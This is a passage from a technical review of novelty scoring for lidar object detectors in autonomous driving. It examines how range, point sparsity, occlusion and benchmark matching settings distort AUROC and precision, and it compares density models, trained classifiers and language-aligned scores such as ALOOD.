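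A direct check would take little extra work. *RESOLVE* (2026), which introduces a dataset from roadside sensors, includes a t-SNE plot of lidar features. Each vector in the plot is the average of a patch of the BEV feature map around one object, coloured by class. Colouring the vectors by range or point count instead would give a first impression of whether sparse objects lie apart from dense ones. A better test would remove points from a nearby car step by step and compute the novelty score each time, so that only the points change. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl et al.) removed random groups of points from scans and recorded how the boxes predicted by PointPillars changed, but it did not record a novelty score.

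### How a known car can look strange

Suppose one feature depends on range. In the training data, 90% of the cars are near the sensor, and their feature values have mean 0 and variance 1. The other 10% are far away, and their values have mean 4 and variance 1. The developer fits a single Gaussian to all the cars. Its mean is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Its variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 2.44. An unknown object near the sensor has a value of 3.

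| Object | Feature | Squared distance, single Gaussian | Squared distance to cars at the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical near car | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Typical far car | 4 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Unknown near object | 3 | 2.8 | 9 |

The single Gaussian gives the ordinary far car a higher novelty score than the unknown object. A squared-distance threshold of about 5.4 accepts 95% of all cars. It rejects nearly half of the far cars but fewer than one in a thousand near cars, and it accepts the unknown object.

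A normalizing flow could fit the two groups separately. If it learned their distribution exactly, the negative log density would be 3.2 for the far car and 3.6 for the near unknown object, correctly giving the unknown object the higher novelty score. But if the unknown object's feature value were 4 instead of 3, it would match the far car's, and no density model using this feature alone could separate them. The model would also need range as an input, which range-conditioned fits provide.

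The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because real vectors have hundreds of features. If a share $p$ of the cars is far and their mean differs from that of the near cars by $\Delta$ in one direction, the squared distance from the pooled mean to the far mean is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2\Delta^2}{1+p(1-p)\Delta^2} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A larger shift also increases the pooled variance, so the squared distance due to the shift can't exceed this limit. With 10% far cars, the limit is 9. In 384 dimensions, the squared distance of ordinary cars averages about 384 with a standard deviation of about 28, so even the largest possible shift would hardly stand out. If far cars were only 1% of the training set, the limit would be 99, and the shift could matter a lot.

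A difference in spread can distort the score more, because it adds up over all features. Suppose the far cars have the same mean as the near ones but a variance of 1.2 instead of 1 in each of 384 independent directions. With 10% far cars, the pooled variance is 1.02. The squared distance then averages 452 for far cars and 376 for near ones, a difference of almost three standard deviations, so most far cars would score as more novel than most near cars. This could happen on real scans if the exact position of the beams makes the feature vectors of sparse objects vary more from car to car.

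The training set makes the problem worse if it contains few distant objects. Wang and colleagues note that nearby objects are usually much more common in training data. A density model fitted to such a set mostly describes cars with many lidar points. The same happens when developers deliberately leave out sparse objects, as Perez and colleagues did when computing their class means.

### How an unknown object can look familiar

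Sparse vectors could also vary less than dense ones if losing points moves them all towards the vector for empty ground. If the variance of far cars were 0.8 instead of 1.2 and everything else stayed the same, their squared distance would average 314, compared with 392 for near cars. Unknown far objects with the same variance, and a mean at a squared distance of 50 from that of the far cars, would average about 365, so they would score as more familiar than ordinary near cars.

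No study shows which of these two cases is closer to the truth. Both could occur at once, with sparse cars moving away from dense cars in feature space while sparse pedestrians move closer to sparse carts.

A person at 80 m returns about six points, in three or four rows. A narrow sign or an upright cart of similar size could return six points in nearly the same places. Only the intensities and small differences in position would then separate the two. If those also matched, the detector would compute the same feature vector for both, and no novelty score based on that vector could tell them apart.

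*GACE*, by Schinagl and colleagues, reports that about 30% of the annotated pedestrians in Waymo have fewer than 20 points. A density model fitted to all pedestrians has to treat these pedestrians' feature vectors as normal. An unfamiliar upright object with 15 points can then fall into the same region of feature space, even if the same object with 500 points would lie far outside it.

The detector has similar trouble with small objects. *GACE* calculates how much SECOND would gain on Waymo if an oracle separated its correct detections from its false ones. Average precision would rise by about 4 points for vehicles, 11 for pedestrians and 14 for cyclists. The confidence scores therefore have much more room for improvement on pedestrians and cyclists, which are smaller and usually have fewer lidar points. This shows how much harder it is to judge a box with few points in it, although it doesn't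 measure novelty.

If sparse objects were left out of the fit, the density model would no longer treat a handful of points as normal. It could then reject the unknown upright object, but it could also reject a real pedestrian at the same range. Kösel and colleagues made a similar choice when training their classifier. They created artificial unknown objects by stretching and shrinking known ones. They used only objects with at least five points so that the examples would be representative, but real unknown objects with three or four points still appear on the road.

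### Occlusion at short range

Occlusion can leave a nearby object with as few points as a distant one, but in a different pattern. If a van hid seven-eighths of the car that Engels and colleagues recorded at 7.6 m, about 225 of its 1,797 points would remain, almost exactly as many as on their car at 24.4 m. The points on the distant car are 13 cm apart vertically and 8 cm horizontally, and they cover all of its visible surface. Those on the partly hidden car would be only 4 cm and 2 cm apart but would cover a small part of it, so a few pillars would be as full as those of any nearby car and the rest would be empty.

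This car has one-eighth of the points expected at its range, as many as a fully visible car would have three times as far away, so neither its range nor its point count describes it well. A density model needs training examples of cars that are close and mostly hidden, and these cars can look very different depending on which part is visible.

Occlusion affects detectors even at close range. KITTI assigns objects a difficulty level based on their height in the camera image, how occluded they are and how much of them lies outside the image. For cars within 35 m, the single network of Engels and colleagues had an average precision of 82.0 at the moderate level and 75.4 at the hard level. Occlusion is only one of the three criteria, so it may explain only part of the difference. In examples from Feng and colleagues (2018), the detector's aleatoric uncertainty was higher at the occluded corners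 of a box than at the corners facing the sensor.

*GACE* shows a similar problem in a scene where a detector gave low confidence to a real, partly hidden pedestrian, although the people and cars around her made her presence plausible. Schinagl and colleagues attribute the low confidence to the atypical pattern of her visible points. A feature-density score could make the same mistake for the same reason, but they didn't test one.

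Occlusion can also hide an unknown object while leaving a known one beside it partly visible. If a parked car hides a stroller and the lower half of the person pushing it, the laser may reach only the person's head and shoulders. The detector then correctly reports a pedestrian with an ordinary feature vector, and the novelty score cannot flag the stroller because the scan contains no points from it.

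Part of the difficulty is that PointPillars represents empty space and hidden space the same way. It fills a pillar with zeros whether the beams passed through without hitting anything or a van blocked them first. The laser scan does contain this difference, because a beam that reaches a wall has crossed all the ground in front of it, but the BEV feature map receives only the points where beams ended. A long car with its rear half behind a van can therefore give the network the same input as a short, unfamiliar object that ends where the van begins.

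## What do the benchmark numbers measure?

Sparse and hidden objects also affect the benchmarks, because the detector often gives them no box. An object without a box has no novelty score, so it can't lower the AUROC. The published figures therefore cover only the objects the detector found, which on nuScenes may be about one in eight of the unknown objects.

### Which objects count

Soum-Fontez and colleagues describe their matching procedure in full. They discard every box whose confidence is below a cut-off, then go through the rest from most to least confident. They match each box to the nearest unmatched annotated object, provided the two centres lie within a set radius. The object's label determines whether the box counts as known or unknown. They exclude any boxes and annotated objects that remain unmatched.

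They report the following matched shares for their CenterPoint detector:

| Dataset | Unknown objects matched | Known objects matched |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 24.1% | 50.2% |
| nuScenes | 12.9% | 45.0% |

The paper's final settings are a cut-off of 0.3 and a radius of 2.0 m. A second table gives 26.2% and 50.6% for these settings on Argoverse 2, and the paper doesn't explain the small difference. On nuScenes, 12.9% of the 4,513 unknown objects is about 580.

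Kösel and colleagues use a radius of 0.5 m. Soum-Fontez and colleagues criticise them for not reporting a matched share. In the PointPillars test, the matched share is 100% by design, because Huang and colleagues kept a pasted object only if the detector gave it a box. They treat missed objects as a separate research problem.

Camera benchmarks have the same gap. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, examined the standard benchmark for novelty scores on image detectors. A detector trained on driving scenes produced no box above the confidence threshold in 59% of the images in one test set, so the published AUROCs for that set came from the other 41%.

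Montoya and colleagues propose measuring unknown recall, the share of all annotated unknown objects that the system both finds and flags as unknown. It was about 14% for objects that resemble the known classes. For objects that resemble them least, it was about 3% with scores based on class outputs and about 9% with feature-based scores, which include the Mahalanobis distance. AUROC and FPR-95 differed little between similar and dissimilar objects. A weakness of unknown recall is that it depends on complete labels, since correctly flagging an unlabelled object does not count.

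### How the settings change the result

Soum-Fontez and colleagues varied the cut-off and the radius on Argoverse 2 to see how much they affect the metrics. The novelty score came from a small classifier trained with labelled unknown objects. The last column below is not in their paper. It gives the unknown recall, which is the matched share multiplied by the share of matched unknown objects that the score rejects.

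| Cut-off | Radius | Unknown matched | Known matched | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.0 m | 38.9% | 55.4% | 84.9 | 62.8 | 17.5 | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 m | 26.2% | 50.6% | 88.6 | 51.1 | 20.0 | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m | 11.7% | 42.4% | 91.4 | 38.7 | 22.1 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 39.0% | 93.6 | 32.6 | 24.8 | 5.1% |

With the strictest settings, AUROC, FPR-95 and AUPR-E are at their best, but the system finds and flags only 5.1% of the unknown objects. With the loosest settings, all three metrics are at their worst, but the system finds and flags almost three times as many unknown objects. It also raises more false alarms, on 2.8% of all annotated known objects instead of 2.0%, and further alarms on unmatched boxes that no metric counts. Still, a developer who chose the settings with the highest AUROC would miss most of the unknown objects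 that the system could have found.

The AUROC varies by almost nine points in this table, whereas the trained classifier of Kösel and colleagues beats maximum softmax by 0.09 points on nuScenes. AUROCs from papers with different matching rules are therefore hard to compare. The order in which boxes are matched to objects also matters. Soum-Fontez and colleagues gained 2.0 points by sorting boxes by the detector's confidence instead of the novelty score. They recommend that papers report the matched share and all these settings.

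A wide radius can also attach the wrong label to a box. Suppose a woman is pushing a stroller whose centre is 1.2 m ahead of her. The detector places one pedestrian box on her and a second, less confident one between her and the stroller, 0.7 m from the stroller's centre. With a radius of 2.0 m, the first box matches the woman and the second matches the stroller, so the second counts as an unknown object even if its feature vector mostly describes the woman. With a radius of 0.5 m, the second box is too far from the stroller to match and is left out.

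With a narrow radius, a 1 m error in the estimated length of a large object, such as a school bus, can be enough to lose the match. The detector probably makes such errors more often on unknown classes because it has never learned their sizes. Narrowing the radius from 2.0 to 0.5 m removed 35% of the matched unknown objects but only 8% of the known ones.

The choice of scans also affects AUPR-E. Soum-Fontez and colleagues evaluate only scans that contain at least one unknown object, which raises AUPR-E from 12.6 to 20.0. The removed scans contain only known objects, so they can add false alarms but no correct warnings. About a quarter of the nuScenes validation scans contain an unknown object. A car on the road also passes through many scenes without one, so 12.6 is closer to the performance a driver would experience.

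### Do strict settings keep the easy objects?

Strict settings probably keep mostly nearby objects with many lidar points. Detectors tend to be less confident about boxes with few points, so a high cut-off removes many of them. Box positions also become less certain with range, so a narrow radius removes more objects at long range. If sparse known objects tend to look novel and sparse unknown ones familiar, removing both groups would raise the AUROC without improving the novelty score.

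The figures fit this explanation. Raising the cut-off from 0.03 to 0.5 at a radius of 2.0 m removes 70% of the matched unknown objects and 23% of the known ones. Unknown objects therefore become much rarer among the scored detections, which alone would lower the AUPR-E. The AUPR-E rises instead, so the remaining objects must be much easier to separate.

But the figures don't show that range or point count is the reason. The lost objects may resemble the known classes less, or the looser settings may add wrongly labelled boxes like the one beside the stroller. Soum-Fontez and colleagues could test this explanation with the data they already have by listing the matched share for each range and point count. If distant and sparse objects drop out no faster than the others as the settings become stricter, the explanation is wrong.

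Some benchmarks openly select objects by range and point count. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded unusual objects on roads with a 128-beam lidar and labelled them up to 150 m away. They evaluate only points within 50 m and objects with at least five points, partly because one of their training datasets has no labels beyond 50 m. A typical object in their dataset averages fewer than 50 points, so many of the objects they keep are still sparse. Readers can see which objects these limits exclude from the results, whereas a confidence cut-off excludes an unknown mixture.

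### A good AUROC from range alone

Range can also distort the AUROC when unknown objects tend to be nearer or farther away than known ones. Suppose that 70% of the unknown objects are far from the sensor, but only 30% of the known ones are. A novelty score that gives every far object a 1 and every near object a 0 would have an AUROC of 0.70, even though it uses only range.

The unknown object is far and the known one is near in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and the score ranks these correctly. Both objects are in the same range group in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs. These are ties and count as half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. Within each range group, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

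If $u$ is the share of unknown objects that are far and $k$ the share of known ones, this score has

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{u-k}{2}$$

The AUROC exceeds 50% whenever more of the unknown objects are far, even though the score contains no information about what an object is.

Range can also hide a useful score. Suppose that a score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that unknown objects score 1 higher on average than known objects at the same range, and that far objects score 1 higher than near ones. Within each range group, its AUROC is 76%. The overall AUROC depends on where the objects stand:

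| Unknown objects that are far | Known objects that are far | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 30% | 70% | 65% |

The same novelty score could perform well on one benchmark and poorly on another. On nuScenes, most unknown objects are small, such as carts and debris. The detector probably finds them mainly at short range, but it can find cars much farther away. If a density model gives distant cars high novelty scores, its AUROC would fall, as in the last row. This may explain part of the flow's poor result on CenterPoint, but Kösel and colleagues don't report the ranges of the matched objects.

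Some novelty scores don't have to infer range from the features. Kösel and colleagues give the box coordinates to both ALOOD and their earlier trained classifier. Adding the box to the adapted object features in ALOOD lowered the FPR-95 from 47.7% to 37.3%, but adding it to the object feature vector in the earlier classifier lowered it only from 39.5% to 39.0%. The box also contains the object's size and heading, so the improvement in ALOOD may come from unusual sizes or from unknown objects standing in different places than known ones. The published tests can't distinguish these explanations.

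### Comparing objects under the same conditions

A fairer evaluation would compare each unknown object only with known objects scanned under similar conditions. For every matched detection, the developer would record the range, the number of points inside the annotated box, and a measure of occlusion. One simple measure is the number of points divided by the number expected for a fully visible object of that size at that range. This ratio would be one-eighth for the car behind the van in the earlier example.

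The developer would then sort the detections into groups with similar values and compute the AUROC within each group $b$. Weighting each group by its number of unknown objects $U_b$ out of the total $U$ gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}} = \sum_b \frac{U_b}{U}\,\text{AUROC}_b$$

This is 50% for the score that depends only on range, which correctly shows that the score is useless. It is 76% in all three rows for the score in the table.

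The usual threshold needs a separate check because it can reject a much larger share of distant known objects than of nearby ones. Reporting both error rates for each group would show this difference. The matched AUROC would not, because it only compares objects within the same group.

Matching on all three quantities at once can remove real information about novelty. Range and point count together nearly determine how much of an object's surface the laser reached, so an unusually large object would be compared only with known objects that show an equally large surface. Its size would no longer help identify it as unknown. Results without matching, with matching on range alone, and with matching on all three would show how much each quantity contributes.

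Dividing the roughly 580 matched unknown objects on nuScenes among 60 groups also leaves fewer than ten per group on average. With ten independent unknown objects and a true AUROC of 80%, the standard error of a group's AUROC can be as large as 13 points. The weighted average over all groups would have a standard error of at most about two points.

The objects aren't independent samples, because nuScenes annotates two scans per second and counts an object again in each one. The 37 annotated animals in the validation set could be a single dog that stays in view for less than 20 seconds. Kösel and colleagues report standard deviations across repeated training runs, all tested on the same objects, so these don't measure how much the scores depend on which objects are in the test set. Resampling whole scenes instead of single detections would estimate this.

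The four main studies of novelty scores on lidar detectors are the PointPillars study, two by Kösel and colleagues, and one by Soum-Fontez and colleagues. None appears to report a matched evaluation, or even a breakdown by range, point count or occlusion. Breakdowns by range are common in work on ordinary detection accuracy, such as Engels and colleagues' comparison of near and far cars, so the omission isn't due to a lack of suitable methods.

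### How many warnings would be correct?

AUROC and FPR-95 also don't show how many of a system's warnings would be correct, because neither depends on how rare unknown objects are. The nuScenes counts allow a rough calculation if we assume that the detector found every annotated object and that the published FPR-95 values held for all of them.

A threshold that accepts 95% of the 204,528 known objects rejects the other 5%, which causes 10,226 false alarms. The flow has an FPR-95 of 85.88%, so it rejects 14.12% of the 4,513 unknown objects, or about 637. Of 10,863 warnings in total, only 637 would be correct, a precision of 5.9%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

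| Score | FPR-95 | Unknown objects caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.00 | 226 | 2.2% |
| Normalizing flow | 85.88 | 637 | 5.9% |
| Energy | 73.80 | 1,182 | 10.4% |
| ODIN | 48.63 | 2,318 | 18.5% |
| Maximum softmax | 44.60 | 2,500 | 19.6% |
| All unknown objects caught | 0.00 | 4,513 | 30.6% |

At this threshold, even a score that caught every unknown object would have a precision of only 31%, because the 5% of known objects it wrongly flags as unknown outnumber all the unknown ones. The validation set contains about 6,000 annotated scans, so the system would raise about 1.7 false alarms per scan. Replacing the reported total with the sum of the listed classes (187,528) would raise the flow's precision only to 6.4%.

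The real precision is probably lower, because detectors miss unknown objects more often than known ones. If objects were matched to detections at the rates Soum-Fontez and colleagues report for nuScenes, there would be about 582 unknown and 92,000 known detections. The flow would correctly flag 82 unknown objects and raise 4,600 false alarms, for a precision of 1.8%. Maximum softmax would have a precision of 6.5%. These figures are only rough, because they combine two studies with different detectors and matching rules.

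This problem doesn't show up in a balanced test. On PointPillars, the flow rejected 73% of unknown objects at the same threshold. Its precision would be 94% with equal numbers of known and unknown objects, as in the resampled test of Huang and colleagues, but 24% with the proportions in nuScenes.

Some of the false alarms may be reasonable. Kösel and colleagues show a mail delivery truck that their classifier rejected as unknown, and they argue that the warning is defensible because the vehicle looks unlike other trucks. The benchmark counts the rejection as an error because trucks are a known class.

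A driving system could also wait until an object has looked novel in several scans before reacting. If errors in different scans were independent, only about one known object in 8,000 would exceed the threshold three times in a row. But a mail truck is likely to look unusual in every scan, and a car half hidden behind a van may stay that way for several seconds, so false alarms would fall by much less. Unknown objects would also have to exceed the threshold three times, and the flow already misses most of them in a single scan.

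## Do trained classifiers and language-aligned features do better?

Several methods keep CenterPoint frozen and replace the density model with a small trained network. They do far better than the normalizing flow on nuScenes, but maximum softmax is a harder baseline to beat because it needs no extra training and was the best logit score. The table compares maximum softmax with a classifier trained on resized objects and with ALOOD, which matches object features to text. All values are percentages from the nuScenes benchmark.

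| CenterPoint version | Score | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Maximum softmax | 88.87 | 44.60 | 13.74 |
| Voxel | Resizing classifier | 88.96 | 36.96 | 24.68 |
| Voxel | ALOOD | 90.15 | 37.26 | 21.52 |
| Pillar | Maximum softmax | 90.44 | 45.99 | 19.26 |
| Pillar | Resizing classifier | 84.17 | 66.74 | 10.17 |
| Pillar | ALOOD | 91.18 | 38.78 | 24.66 |

ALOOD does better than maximum softmax on both versions, with an AUROC about one point higher and an FPR-95 about seven points lower. The resizing classifier has a similar FPR-95 on the voxel version but does much worse than maximum softmax on the pillar version.

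### Learning from resized objects

A classifier that separates known from unknown objects needs examples of both, but developers rarely have labelled unknown objects. Kösel and colleagues (2024) make artificial ones by resizing known objects. They take half of the annotated objects that have at least five points and rescale each one separately in length, width and height. For each axis, they draw a factor between 0.1 and 0.5 with 80% probability, or between 1.5 and 3 with 20% probability. They avoid factors near 1 because a slightly larger car, for example, would still be a known object.

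About half of the artificial objects are therefore smaller in every direction (0.8³ = 51%), fewer than 1% are larger in every direction, and the rest are smaller in some directions and larger in others. For example, factors of 0.3, 0.4 and 2 turn a car 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high into an object 1.2 m long, 0.6 m wide and 3 m high. Using the same factor for all three axes lowered the AUPR-E from 24.7 to 20.7.

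The frozen detector processes the altered scan, and a three-layer network learns to output 1 for resized objects and 0 for unaltered ones. The network's input is the 512-channel neck vector, 64 numbers computed from the box, and 64 from the ten logits and the predicted label. Kösel and colleagues expect contradictions among these inputs, such as a label that doesn't fit the logits, to reveal unknown objects. Adding the logits and label to the neck vector raised the AUPR-E from 20.8 to 23.9. The network has about 250,000 weights and adds about 2 ms to the detector's running time.

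On the voxel version, the classifier's AUROC is almost the same as maximum softmax's, but its FPR-95 and AUPR-E are much better. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, so the classifier must rank some of the less novel-looking unknown objects lower than maximum softmax does. This matters little to a system that can tolerate only a few false alarms, because it would miss those objects with either score.

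The practical gain is still modest. In the rough precision calculation for nuScenes, the classifier would catch 2,845 unknown objects, compared with 2,500 for maximum softmax, and precision would rise from 19.6% to 21.8%.

In ALOOD, Kösel and colleagues attribute part of the classifier's success to the nuScenes benchmark, whose many small unknown objects resemble shrunken known ones. They say the classifier struggles with unknown objects that differ strongly from the known classes.

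Resizing could also make the classifier learn to rely on the wrong feature, because a shrunken object keeps all its laser points. A car shrunk to 0.3 of its size in every direction has 0.09 of its original surface area, so its points are about 11 times as dense as those on a real object of that size at the same range. The gap in the points behind it also stays as wide as the original car. Kösel and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial objects don't look like real lidar data, but point out that this affects only training. It could still hurt the results, since a classifier that has learned to rely on unnaturally dense points would miss a real cart.

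This could explain the poor result on the pillar version. The pillar encoder's output can depend on point count, so the unnatural density may be easier to detect there. Alternatively, the resizing factors and training settings, which Kösel and colleagues developed on the voxel version, may not suit the pillar version. Testing the classifier on held-out resized objects would help decide between these explanations. If it recognised nearly all of them but missed most real unknown objects, it would have learned to detect the resizing.

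### Which training examples work best?

Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained their classifier, HD-OOD3D, on Argoverse 2 with six sources of unknown examples. The table also includes ODIN, the best logit score they tested, for comparison.

| Source of unknown examples | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors of known objects with random noise added | 66.5 | 84.5 | 3.7 |
| Computer models of household objects | 70.6 | 78.7 | 5.0 |
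| Blends of two known objects | 72.1 | 72.4 | 7.4 |
| Resized known objects | 77.2 | 75.3 | 6.3 |
| The five most confident unmatched detections | 81.9 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| True labels of unknown objects | 86.8 | 51.1 | 20.0 |
| None (ODIN) | 85.9 | 61.6 | 9.8 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every entry of the feature vector. A classifier can learn to recognise such noise without learning anything about strollers or school buses, whose feature vectors come from real laser points. The household objects include chairs, lamps and wardrobes from the ModelNet collection, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues attribute the weak result to the objects being artificial. They blend two known objects by matching the points of one to those of the other and placing new points between each pair.

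Labelling unmatched detections works best among the sources that need no labels of unknown objects. In each training scan, Soum-Fontez and colleagues take the five most confident boxes that don't overlap an annotated known object and treat them as unknown. Five boxes per scan worked better than two, ten or twenty. Some of these boxes contain real unknown objects, and others are probably false detections on walls or bushes.

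Kösel and colleagues object in ALOOD that this method needs unknown objects in the training scans and a detector that can find them. Soum-Fontez and colleagues kept the training scans that contain the 11 unknown classes, so their classifier could train on unlabelled examples of the same classes it was later tested on. A company with large amounts of unlabelled driving data would have the same advantage with rare objects, but not with objects that never appear in its recordings.

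ODIN beats all five of these sources on every metric in the table, even though it needs no additional training. Soum-Fontez and colleagues conclude that trained classifiers are better than scores taken directly from the detector, but on Argoverse 2 this holds only when the classifier has true labels of unknown objects. They didn't test maximum softmax, which did better than ODIN on nuScenes.

Even when the classifier trains on true labels for the classes that count as unknown in the test, it accepts 51% of the unknown objects. Better artificial examples alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Some errors may come from the 2 m matching radius, which can give a box the label of a neighbouring object. Others may come from objects with too few points to tell apart.

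The size of the classifier's lead over ODIN is also uncertain. Soum-Fontez and colleagues report an AUROC of 86.8 for the full method in two tables and 88.6 in two others. The other metrics are identical across these tables, so one of the AUROCs is probably an error. The lead is 0.9 points if 86.8 is correct and 2.7 points if 88.6 is.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues also trained the 2024 classifier of Kösel and colleagues on the true labels. It had an AUROC of 88.6, an FPR-95 of 43.2 and an AUPR-E of 27.1, matching or beating HD-OOD3D on all three. They still prefer their own method because the older classifier's AUPR-S was only 70.5. They interpret that low score as a loss of detection accuracy on the known classes, but the detector is frozen, so its boxes and labels can't change.

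An AUPR-S of 70.5 is also implausible in itself. If 2% of the scored objects are unknown, even the worst ranking, in which every unknown object looks more familiar than every known one, gives an AUPR-S of about 92. The curve probably contains a calculation error, in which case this figure is no reason to prefer HD-OOD3D.

### Matching objects to sentences

ALOOD needs no examples of unknown objects. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Kösel and colleagues use only CLIP's text encoder and keep it frozen. For each known training object, they generate a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", and for some objects they add the position, dimensions and heading.

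The text encoder turns the sentence into a vector $t$. A trained linear layer turns the object's features, including the box information, into a vector $v$ of the same length. Training then increases the cosine similarity between $v$ and the sentences of the object's own class, relative to the other sentences in the batch:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{r=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_i,t_r)/\tau)}$$

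Here $N$ is the number of objects in the batch, $P_i$ is the set of objects with the same class as object $i$, and $\tau$ is a learned constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

To score a new detection, ALOOD compares its vector with ten stored text vectors, one for each known class. The score is the highest similarity multiplied by the length of $v$ (its norm), and a low value suggests an unknown object:

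$$s(v) = \lVert v\rVert\,\max_c \cos(v,t_c) = \max_c \frac{v^{\top}t_c}{\lVert t_c\rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the largest of ten weighted sums of the entries of $v$. A linear classifier computes its logits the same way, so ALOOD's score is a form of MaxLogit with class weights taken from text. The detector's own MaxLogit reaches an AUROC of only 85.89 on the voxel version, so the new features and training help.

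It is less clear how much the language contributes. When Kösel and colleagues trained ALOOD with only the short sentences, the AUROC fell from 90.15 to 89.29. With those sentences, the text encoder supplies just ten fixed vectors, one per class. The similarities between them could help, for instance if the vectors for truck and bus are close together. But ten arbitrary, well-separated vectors might work just as well, and Kösel and colleagues didn't test this.

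The gain over maximum softmax also depends on the box information. Without it, the AUROC is 88.71, slightly below that of maximum softmax. Kösel and colleagues report only one value per setting for ALOOD, so it is unclear how much of the remaining AUROC gain could be due to chance. They also compared design choices on the validation set they used for the final results, which may slightly inflate them.

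### Does feature length track point count?

ALOOD's training loss contains only cosine similarities, which don't depend on the length of $v$, so the loss doesn't directly determine how long the vector of a car or pedestrian should be. Its length is a by-product of how strongly the network responds to the object.

Kösel and colleagues found that multiplying by this length separated known from unknown objects better with all three scoring rules they tried (MaxLogit, maximum softmax and energy). They attribute this to the network training only on known objects and therefore responding differently to unknown ones. However, the length may also depend on the number of laser points.

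*Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes how the centre of an object is often empty and gets its features from filled voxels nearby. An object with few filled voxels could therefore have weaker features at its centre and a shorter feature vector, though the network's normalisation layers and learned offsets could counteract this.

In the following made-up example, the distant car fits its class as well as the nearby one, but has fewer points and a vector half as long.

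| Object | Highest cosine similarity | Vector length | ALOOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby car | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Distant car | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Nearby cart | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |

By similarity alone, the cart is the most novel of the three. After multiplying by length, the distant car is.

A dependence on point count could also make ALOOD look better than it is. The carts and debris in nuScenes return fewer points than a car at the same range. If fewer points meant shorter vectors, ALOOD would tend to flag these objects even if their shapes were ordinary.

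Kösel and colleagues don't compare vector length with range or point count, and no other published study appears to do so for lidar detectors. One test would be whether length rises with point count among known cars alone. Another would be to compute the AUROC with and without the length factor for objects with similar point counts. If length helped only when sparse and dense objects were mixed, it would mostly be a measure of point count.

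### An earlier learned embedding

An older method also relies on unknown objects producing responses that don't clearly favor one known class. In *Open-set 3D Object Detection*, Cen, Yun and colleagues (2021) retrained the detector SECOND to place each object in a space with one dimension per known class. They argued that an ordinary classifier divides the whole feature space among the known classes and leaves no room for unknown objects.

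Each class has a fixed target vector called a prototype. With three classes, the prototypes are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Training pulls each object towards the prototype of its own class and pushes it away from the others. Cen and colleagues expect unknown objects to end up in the middle, because no prototype attracts them.

They measure this by summing an object's distances to all the prototypes. A typical car at (3, 0, 0) is 0 from its own prototype and 4.2 from each of the other two, for a sum of 8.5. An object in the middle, at (1, 1, 1), is 2.4 from each prototype, and its lower sum of 7.3 marks it as unknown.

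Unlike a Mahalanobis distance, the score can treat an object as known even when it is far from every class. A vector at (−5, −5, −5), for example, would count as known because its sum is 32. The method works only if unknown objects end up in the middle, and the training data contain no unknown objects to ensure this.

Cen and colleagues tested their detector on KITTI, with vans and trucks as the unknown objects. Average precision on unknown objects was 3.9 with a simple softmax threshold, 4.7 with the learned embedding and 5.8 after adding the distance sum. It rose to 9.7 when they also drew new boxes around clusters of nearby laser points. A detector trained with labels for vans and trucks reached 80.6. Average precision also depends on how accurate the boxes are, so these figures aren't comparable with an AUROC.

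The retraining and the new label also reduced mean average precision on the known classes to 66.8, compared with 70.5 for the ordinary detector. Methods that keep the detector frozen avoid this loss, but they have to use features that the detector learned for another purpose.

### Adding cameras and more names

ALOOD compares objects only with the names of known classes, so it can't match a cart to the words "shopping cart". Newer open-vocabulary detectors are designed to find objects outside the training classes, usually by describing them in words. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) presents a detector that predicts, for each box, a vector in a space shared with language. A developer could compare this vector with the names of both known classes and likely unknown objects. An object whose name wasn't included could still get the wrong label.

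*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) includes a test that is closer to a novelty score for an existing detector. The test adds camera evidence to a lidar-only CenterPoint at inference time, using image masks and a fixed three-state rule, without joint training of the camera and lidar networks. Such a check could help when an object has few lidar points and an ambiguous shape but is clear in the image.

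Other work tries to detect more unknown objects, so that more of them get a box. In *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the image model SAM to outline objects of any class in camera images. They convert the outlines into 3D boxes and use these to train a detector that combines images with 3D points. They report an average recall up to 16.0% higher than earlier open-world detectors. The detector doesn't predict whether an object is known, so a driving system would still need a novelty score, but it could apply that score to more of the unknown objects.

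Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, drop the distinction between known and unknown objects. Their detector labels an object as harmful if it lies in a zone ahead of the car whose length and direction depend on speed and steering. They use data from the CARLA simulator, so we don't yet know how well this works on real scans.

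## Do density scores on single points do better?

The scores discussed so far all need a box, and on nuScenes a CenterPoint detector produced a usable box for only about one in eight unknown objects. A segmentation network assigns a class and computes a feature vector for every laser point, so a density model can score the points of a stroller even if no detector has put a box around it. Several published AUROCs for point scores are above 90%. But the highest come from methods that don't fit a density, and the only one reported by range is much lower beyond 20 m.

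### What carries over to detectors

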